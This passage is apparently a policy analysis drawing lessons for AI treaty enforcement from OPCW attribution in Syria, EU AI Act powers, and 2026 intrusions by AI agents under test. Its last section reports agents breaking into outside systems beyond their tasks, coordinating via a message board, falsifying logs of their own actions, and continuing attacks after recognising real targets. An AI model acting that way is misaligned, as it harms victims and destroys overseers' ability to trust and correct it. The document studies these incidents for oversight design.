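| Attack | Chemical | Fact-finding report | Attribution report | Named as responsible | Time from attack to attribution |
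|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | November 2017 and June 2018 | 8 April 2020 | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | May 2018 | 12 April 2021 | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | March 2019 | 27 January 2023 | Syrian air force | 4 years 10 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | January 2022 | 22 February 2024 | Islamic State | 8 years 6 months |

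The investigations took much less time than the table suggests. The team finished the Ltamenah report in about ten months, the Marea report in 13 months and the Douma report in two years. Much of the remaining delay came from the team's backlog and from the period when nobody had authority to attribute attacks. Islamic State fighters had also shelled Marea with mustard gas on 21 August 2015, eleven days before the attack in the table. The joint mechanism already existed by then, and it attributed that attack within about a year.

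The team names a perpetrator only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person or organisation was involved (OPCW, 2020). It needs enough reliable information, consistent with other information, to persuade "an ordinarily prudent person". The International Criminal Court uses a similar test to issue an arrest warrant, but needs much stronger proof to convict.

The team establishes facts, while the member states decide whether a government has broken the convention and courts decide whether a person is guilty. Once the team had shown that Syria's air force dropped the bombs, there was little doubt that the act was legally attributable to Syria, because an air force is a state organ. The team may also name legal persons, including companies.

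The team cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Syria and some other member states refused to recognise it, but the team decided not to treat their refusal as evidence of guilt. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, later held Iran's lack of cooperation against it.

### How the team traced a sarin bomb to the Syrian air force

On the morning of 24 March 2017, at least 16 people in the rebel-held town of Ltamenah fell ill with breathing trouble and pinpoint pupils. The fact-finders concluded that someone had very likely used sarin. The attribution team then had to decide whether the sarin came from an air attack or whether rebels had staged the attack to blame the government, by setting off a conventional explosion and adding sarin.

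The team first examined the weather and the crater. Light winds and a layer of warmer air above the ground would have kept sarin from dispersing. The crater was about 2.5 metres wide, which was consistent with a bomb carrying a small explosive charge to release a chemical. But someone with enough skill could have chosen that morning for its weather and made a similar crater with explosives, so neither fact ruled out staging.

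Flight records were more useful. Opposition spotters watched the airbases and warned people of approaching aircraft. Their reports and other flight data showed a Syrian Su-22 leaving Shayrat airbase between 5:30 and 5:45 and attacking Ltamenah, where witnesses saw or heard a warplane. Only Syria's air force flew the Su-22 in that area, and no American-led coalition aircraft were there that day.

Investigators also compared the shape and wall thickness of a heavy, cone-shaped piece of metal from the crater with drawings of two Syrian chemical bombs, and concluded that it was probably part of the nose of an M4000. The OPCW had received the piece almost eleven months after the attack. To check that nobody had swapped it, the team interviewed the people who had handled it and confirmed where those people had filmed it. The team did not rely on a second piece because it could not be sure where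 the metal came from or fully trace who had held it.

Two laboratories found sarin on the piece of bomb and in a soil sample from the crater. The M4000 bomb holds the ingredients of sarin in separate compartments until the crew mixes them shortly before loading. Mixing them leaves other chemicals behind, and those in the samples closely matched what chemists would expect from Syria's ingredients and methods. To stage the attack, a rebel group would have needed sarin of that type, pieces of an M4000 and a Syrian jet overhead at the right time.

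The team concluded that an Su-22 of the 50th Brigade had dropped the bomb. It judged that such attacks happened only on orders from the highest level of the armed forces, but could not establish who had given the order in this case.

The attack on Ltamenah's hospital the next day was harder to trace through chemistry, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial product. A medical expert could not say with high confidence from the hospital records alone that chlorine had caused the patients' symptoms. The team relied instead on intercepted communications, witnesses who had watched the helicopter, and a cylinder that fitted the hole in the hospital's roof. At Douma, where the gas killed 43 people, the team commissioned test drops of cylinders and modelled how the gas had spread (OPCW (2023)).

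### How the team traced mustard shells to the Islamic State

The Marea investigation, described by the OPCW (2024), concerned an artillery attack, so investigators had no flight path to trace. Islamic State fighters were trying to capture Marea when shells struck several parts of the town on the morning of 1 September 2015. At least six of the shells leaked a black liquid that smelled of garlic. Eleven people who touched the liquid developed symptoms of exposure to sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs.

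The shells were ordinary 122-mm artillery rounds that someone had altered to carry a liquid. The team worked out where they had been fired from and used maps of the front line to place the guns in territory held by the Islamic State. It studied how the mustard had been made and compared it with mustard from state programmes and from other attacks in Syria and Iraq. It also obtained letters, receipts and command orders, and searched anonymous websites for discussions of chemical weapons.

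The attribution team concluded that only the Islamic State had the means, motive and ability to carry out the 2015 mustard attack. The fact-finders had already reported in 2022 that the fire came from areas the group controlled, according to 24.krd's *Mustard agent used in ISIS Syria shelling in 2015*. The attribution team added evidence about the group's weapons production and command, and considered whether anyone else could have fired the shells. It used 29 witness statements and data from 30 samples, compared with 66 statements and 70 samples in the Douma investigation.

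### What followed for Syria and for the Islamic State

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW.

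No member had received this punishment before, but i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* called it largely symbolic. Some governments had already used force without waiting for the OPCW. The United States fired missiles at Shayrat three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. It then bombed Syrian sites with Britain and France a week after the Douma attack, almost five years before the attribution report.

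The Islamic State had no vote in the OPCW to suspend, and it had lost its last Syrian territory in 2019, nearly five years before the report on Marea. Its members could still face war crimes charges. The OPCW must share its evidence with a UN body that prepares case files for courts. States must also outlaw and punish chemical attacks on their territory.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy his remaining chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors now have a permanent presence in the country. Assad's government declared 26 sites in 2013, but the OPCW believes there were about 100 more. In May 2026 the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. A Syrian official said some munitions resembled those used in past attacks, which supports the team's findings, but the OPCW has not yet published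 a detailed comparison.

The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, reports that the decision was made by consensus. AP (2026) reported that the Council approved plans to destroy part of the stockpile at the same meeting. Syria therefore regained its vote for cooperating, before the stockpile had been destroyed. The suspension lasted more than five years, and the hidden sites were finally opened because of a change of government, which the OPCW did not bring about.

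### Russia's and Syria's objections

In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018), Syria's ambassador called the 2018 decision political and said it had no basis in the convention. Russia agreed, and also argued that the OPCW had no right to assess the joint mechanism's findings because it had not created the mechanism (Russian Embassy in Nepal, *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions*, 2018).

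Supporters could point to Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide any matter within the convention's scope and review compliance. Under the convention's annex, inspectors must also report information that might identify the origin of a weapon. A weapon's origin is not quite the same as its user, so Russia's objection had some basis in the text. But the Conference needs to know who broke the rules in order to review compliance, and the text does not forbid it from asking its own staff to find out.

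According to a document that the United Nations (2020) circulated, Western countries imposed the team in breach of the convention's consensus principle. Under the convention, members should seek consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote when they cannot reach it. If every decision had needed consensus, Syria could have blocked any investigation of itself.

The two governments also claimed that rebels and rescue workers had staged attacks. The team tested this possibility in each case and asked Syria for supporting evidence, but received none. The claim had some support inside the OPCW in the case of Douma. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, judged in a paper leaked in 2019 that the two cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The attribution team later examined other ways the cylinders could have arrived and still concluded that a helicopter had dropped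 them.

Russia and Syria criticised the investigators for working remotely and relying on samples that other people had collected. This was a weakness, but Syria was largely responsible for it because it had refused to let the team in. Outsiders also cannot fully check the Ltamenah report, because the OPCW removed officers' names from the public version and only member states can read the full analysis of the sarin.

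### Choices for an AI body

The fight over the OPCW's powers could have been avoided if the convention had originally authorized inspectors to identify who carried out attacks. An AI treaty could give its inspectors permanent authority to identify violators and state that this covers companies as well as governments. If the authority had to be renewed, a government whose developer was under investigation might be able to end the case by blocking renewal, as Russia did.

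Members of an AI body would also have to decide what they vote on. OPCW members voted to give the organization the power to name users of chemical weapons, and later to punish Syria, but they did not vote on whether each report was correct, so Syria's allies could not block the findings in a vote. A two-thirds rule works less well in a small body. If all ten members of a coalition vote, four can block a decision. In an agreement between only two countries, such as the United States and China, either could block any finding that needed both votes. Ignoring abstentions helps somewhat, since a state that fears retaliation can abstain without blocking the decision.

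"Reasonable grounds" would be a suitable standard of proof for demanding an explanation or ordering a temporary halt to a training run. A body might want stronger proof before ordering a company to delete a model, since a mistake would be hard to undo.

Even the team's fastest report took ten months, far longer than a large training run may last. Investigators could still find sarin on a piece of metal almost a year after the attack, but a company may delete its computer logs much sooner. An AI agreement would therefore have to require developers and data centres to preserve records before any accusation, and let the body's staff issue a provisional finding within days. Members could then suspend the developer's access to chips while the full investigation continued.

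## The European Union's powers over AI developers

The European Union can fine companies, including foreign ones, whereas the OPCW could name Syria's air force but could not fine or prosecute anyone. The Union's 27 member states have given it the power to pass laws that bind companies directly, and a Californian developer that sells a model in Europe has to obey them just as a French one does. Its main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies use to build chatbots and AI agents.

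The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of this work. A board of national representatives advises it, but member states do not vote on fines against particular developers. A government that fears retaliation can therefore lobby the Commission against a fine but cannot veto it.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a developer that puts a model on the market under its own name. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The basic duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's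 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From the first question to the fine

A developer based outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before selling a model there (Article 54). The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the Union and sometimes gets early warning of a possible breach, but it cannot recover a fine from the representative because only the developer is liable.

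Under Article 90, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026. The AI Office can also act without an alert. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the Union, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

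The Commission's next step is usually to request information (Article 91). The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for hiding its records even if it never proves what they would have shown.

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel (Article 92). It must first consult the board of national representatives, and it may hire independent experts. The Commission can demand access through an API, the interface by which other programs use a model, or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. But its staff have no right to enter a data centre in California, so they depend on the developer to give them the same model it actually runs.

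Article 93 contains the strongest measures. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model. Withdrawal needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would surely ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

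The developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. This would suit a case where both sides agree on a remedy but not on whether anyone broke the law.

Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own computers means cutting off its European users. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people will have copied them, and a recall cannot retrieve the copies. Article 93 does not mention deleting a model or stopping a training run. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the developer can still use it elsewhere and may keep much of what it gained from the violation.

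Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that sellers of other products already have under European law. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, but the total could not exceed ten years. Companies would see the evidence in the file only through outside advisers.

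The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take account of any commitments the developer has made.

The developer can then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, normally within two months. The Court can cancel, reduce or raise the fine, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model would have to persuade a judge to pause the order while the case continued.

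### Fines and the loss of the European market

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

In the deterrence example given earlier, the invented chances of detection, attribution and response multiplied to 0.21. With that figure,

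expected fine = 0.21 × €600 million = €126 million

€126 million is about 0.6% of the developer's yearly turnover. If its managers expected to gain more than that from the violation, the fine alone would not deter them.

The Union's chances may be better than that. A model on the market carries its provider's name, which makes attribution easier, and a single institution decides on the response. If the probability of attribution rose to 0.95 and that of response to 0.8, detection, still at 0.6, would be the lowest of the three. Their product would be 0.456, and the expected fine would be about €274 million.

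Losing the European market could cost a developer more than the fine, depending on how profitable its European business is. Suppose the same developer makes a fifth of its sales, or €4 billion, in the Union. With a profit margin of 25%, each year of exclusion costs it €1 billion. With a margin below 15%, a year's exclusion costs less than the maximum fine, but the losses continue until the exclusion ends. A developer that was losing money on its European customers might save money at first by leaving, but its investors would probably worry about giving up a large market to competitors.

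The prospect of losing a market can push a developer to comply with a regulator, as happened on a small scale in Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who did not want it to train on their data. These changes were easy to make, and a developer told to give up its most capable model would face a much harder choice.

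### Models still in testing

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, and lawyers began to argue about whether the Act covered these incidents.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained in September that the law did not apply to research or testing and left Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the European market, for example through a cyberattack (Boursorama, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, 2026). Another official gave a narrower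 reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the Union's market.

The Commission has some support in the Act's text, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. But that duty applies only to models the Act covers, which may not include an escaped test model that was never offered to a European customer. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised a similar argument about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. According to that argument, the Act would give the AI Office a basis for some oversight if Anthropic planned to release Mythos in the Union. No court has decided the question.

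This gap matters for a future treaty because the developer it most needs to reach might train a forbidden model in secret and use it only inside the company, perhaps to speed up its own research. On the narrow reading of the AI Act, the Commission could not act until that model caused damage in Europe. A treaty could close the gap by imposing duties at the training stage, as the proposals with FLOP thresholds do, whether or not the company ever sold the model.

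### What the Commission has done since August 2026

In July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it about their agents' intrusions. On 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some of the most advanced developers had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how these companies protected their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how much access they gave to outside testers, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked companies that had not published a summary of their training data to explain how they complied with copyright rules.

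In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received the questions on safety and about twenty had received the questions on copyright. TVN24 reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). The Commission used the same procedure for developers from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

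The scientific panel held a special meeting on the intrusions on 9 October and helped write further questions. The AI Office sent the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the Union was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

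In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission needed to question the two companies again. They had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so finding those cases would require monitoring by someone else, or at least a requirement to keep detailed logs.

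No fine, withdrawal order or court case under the rules for general-purpose models had become public by early December 2026. Virkkunen said that the first steps were always requests for information and that formal investigations could follow.

Investigations under the Union's other digital laws have taken years. In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation of Meta under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, partly over scam advertisements. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data and on the tools for reporting illegal content. It issued its preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026), and Meta still has months to reply. If an AI case begun in November 2026 moved at the same pace, the developer would receive its first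 preliminary findings in the spring of 2028 and might wait until the middle of 2029 for the rest, by which time it could have released several new models. The Commission's best chance of acting sooner is Article 93, which lets it request measures without first completing a case for a fine.

### Staff, money and lost services

In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about four safety staff for each of the ten or so developers that received the safety questions. Those developers also employ many of the specialists the Office would like to hire. Benifei has questioned whether the Office has the resources and political support to act quickly. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own reports,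 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Union's general budget pays for the AI Office. Member states provide most of that budget, largely in proportion to their national incomes, so they do not have to negotiate who pays for each case the Commission opens. Fines go into the same budget. An international AI body could copy this arrangement fairly easily, because the sums are small compared with what governments spend on defence or AI.

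The economic losses from withdrawing a service are harder to share. If the Commission withdrew a widely used model, European companies with products built on it would have to rebuild them on another, while competitors elsewhere carried on as before. Several American developers have their European headquarters in Ireland, which would lose jobs and tax revenue if they left. Other members would lose much less, and the AI Act does not compensate Ireland or anyone else for the difference.

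### The fine on X and the American response

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million after finding that X had misled users by selling the blue check marks that had once shown an account was verified, had kept a poor public record of its advertisements, and had obstructed researchers who wanted data.

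American officials called the fine an attack on American companies. On 16 December the US trade representative's office threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the Union kept enforcing its digital rules in ways the office considered discriminatory. It named several possible targets, including the software company SAP, the music service Spotify and Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

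A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act but had left office more than a year before the fine. The others ran private organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. Two were British, although Britain had left the Union in 2020 and had no part in the fine.

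The State Department did not present the visa bans as a direct response to the fine, and its complaints covered years of European policy. Still, the bans and the trade threat show that retaliation for a Commission decision might fall on others. The United States targeted individuals and companies that could neither have made the decision nor reversed it. The rules on countermeasures also do not apply to most visa refusals, because a state can usually refuse a foreigner a visa without breaking any obligation.

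The Commission kept fining American companies after President Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules for digital markets. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their market power. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the risk of retaliation reduced or delayed its fines against X or Google.

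If the United States did impose tariffs, member states would have to agree on how to respond. Since 2023 the Union has had a law against economic coercion, which allows it to respond with tariffs or limits on services. A qualified majority of governments, usually 15 of the 27 with at least 65% of the Union's population, must first decide that coercion has taken place. A member with large exports to the United States can vote against that finding, although it cannot veto the original fine on an American developer.

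### How far direct powers can reach

Supporters of direct enforcement can point out that the Commission does not have to prove that the American government controlled OpenAI or failed to supervise it. The Commission also does not need that government's permission to question companies, and the companies that received the first safety questions have answered them. Google's new search results suggest that fines can change what a large American company does, at least when it does not intend to leave Europe.

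A developer could still leave the European market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back within days. A developer that left would lose its European customers but escape most of the Commission's power. National courts in the Union enforce the Commission's fines against assets there, but American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A company with no European bank accounts or offices could probably ignore a fine, and its agents could still attack European computers from abroad.

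A developer's threat to leave the European market is less credible if other large markets impose the same conditions, and more credible if European companies cannot do without its model. The Union depends heavily on American AI and cloud computing. An unnamed European official quoted by Boursorama acknowledged that this dependence would make it harder to confront American developers, and thought Europe should build more of its own technology. That would take years, but the Commission already has to decide what to do about the 2026 intrusions.

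A developer's home government can also decide whether the Union gets access to a model. The US government sharply restricted the distribution of Mythos outside the United States, and the Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got permission to test it only after months of negotiation. Since August the Commission has been able to require access to models that the Act covers. If the US government forbade a developer to grant that access, the developer would have to break either American or European law, and its managers, staff and data centres are mostly in the United States. The Commission could fine the developer or close the European market to it, but could not force it to hand over the model.

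## Detecting and attributing the 2026 intrusions by AI agents

The AI Office's November questions concerned AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer. Between April and July 2026, agents that American developers were training or testing broke into the systems of a software platform, an Australian government agency and several companies. No international AI agreement prohibited these intrusions, but they give a rough idea of how soon an enforcement body would learn that a developer had breached such an agreement, and how much of the breach it could prove.

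### How the intrusions came to light

| Intrusion | Date of act | Who noticed | When the developer knew | Notice to victim or government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June (Australian time) | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
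| Three organisations, by Anthropic's Claude models | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | 30 July |
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | Google or its contractor | Late July | Date not public | 18 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the only one of these victims known to have noticed an intrusion itself. It cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI came forward five days later.

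The other discoveries largely followed from that one. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three intrusions by 24 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything. All three intrusions started from tests run with Irregular, a contractor that measures models' hacking ability. Irregular told the other affected developers in late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI searched its old records and found the Medicare intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, most of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

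Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only after a press report. It said it had detected them in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google thought it didn't need to tell the public because the model had stopped on its own, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. But in at least one case Gemini had already entered a real company's service by guessing a password. If an agreement let developers decide which intrusions were worth reporting, some would leave out cases like this.

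### The delay in telling Australia

The Medicare portal publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into it and retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Australia learned of the intrusion slowly, and OpenAI caused most of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the sequence from emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The intrusion took place on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording it. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating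 the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September and rated the incident low impact. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. In the meantime, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim government may therefore want to control the timing of an announcement too. An enforcement body that relied on victims to pass on reports could learn of intrusions late.

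At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### What an enforcement body would have known

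OpenAI had warnings well before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. They took the server offline and made some repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI conceded that some of these early signals could have prompted a faster response.

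An enforcement body that relied on public announcements would have learned on 16 July of the attack, on 21 July of OpenAI's part in it, and only in September of the Medicare and Gemini cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, already keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, but it would not have solved this problem. An AI system writes text for the monitor, including for the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and the OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views.

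If developers had been required to report serious security alerts within two days, the body could have received a report by 29 June, or by 7 July at the latest. That assumes OpenAI's staff would have recognised the alert as serious, and on 27 June they did not. After the second alert, the leaders in charge of incident response also had not grasped how much the agents were communicating.

The body could read the company's records itself rather than rely on the company's judgement, but this would be expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, or $15 million a month, to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of its records using around 7,000 specialised chips.

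A secret training run would be even harder to detect than an intrusion, because there would be no victim to report it, as Hugging Face did.

### The evidence that pointed to OpenAI

The two companies established OpenAI's role by comparing their records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Because the two companies had collected their records separately, these matches were much stronger evidence than a confession alone.

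Hugging Face's evidence could lead investigators to OpenAI but could not show which models had acted or what instructions they had received. That information was in OpenAI's transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI concluded from its investigation that an unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack, that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out a smaller part, and that nobody had intended it.

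OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes findings that Hugging Face could not have made from its own systems. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The reviewers thought the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, whereas early accounts had described them as looking for the answers to a test.

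The review was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They could ask for data but could not search the company's servers themselves, and they could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the reviewers stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted they worried that a harsh process might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their findings.

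OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed not to assess how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The account of what OpenAI's staff did after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Those are the facts an enforcement body would most need to decide whether the company had been negligent.

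The records had weaknesses. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, although all the cases the reviewers found were small experiments. Agents had also gained control of systems that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it for the investigation. The reviewers thought tampering with the messages was unlikely but could not rule it out. Because the transcripts were so long, the reviewers had to rely on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

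OPCW investigators in Syria had to ask who had handled a piece of metal between the crater and the laboratory. Investigators of an AI agent have to ask who has handled its logs, which the agent itself may have altered. An agreement could require developers to copy their logs to a separate store that neither the agents nor the company's staff can change. Outside investigators would also need time. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

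### The contractor's mistake

Irregular had built the environment in which the Claude and Gemini intrusions began. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives two main causes: the environment had unintended internet access, and the name Irregular's engineers invented for a target company matched a real website. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so the models at first mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Irregular's tests also led to intrusions by models from OpenAI and Meta.

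Constantin argued that these cases amounted to one failure by one supplier, not four separate losses of control. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but it does not explain what they did there. One of Anthropic's older models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company but continued the attack in all four runs. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the setup and the records more thoroughly.

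The contractor's mistake also does not explain the other two cases in the table. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own test environment, and the Medicare agent was researching public spending for one of OpenAI's internal tests.

A treaty could hold the developer responsible for any test it commissions and leave the developer to recover its losses from the contractor. Otherwise each could blame the other, possibly from different countries. Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor.

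Contractors could also help with detection, because they see the work of several competing developers. Irregular knew by late July that the same problem had affected more than one client, but it waited to publish its account until all the affected clients had spoken publicly. Some security professionals found the disclosures about such incidents inadequate, and The Record noted that Irregular's lacked details such as the number of incidents. If Irregular had been required to report directly to an international body, that body could have connected the cases about seven weeks before Google's confirmation.

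### An act that nobody intended

The published evidence does not suggest that anyone at these companies ordered an intrusion. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But METR and Redwood found in their review that some agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and took part anyway.

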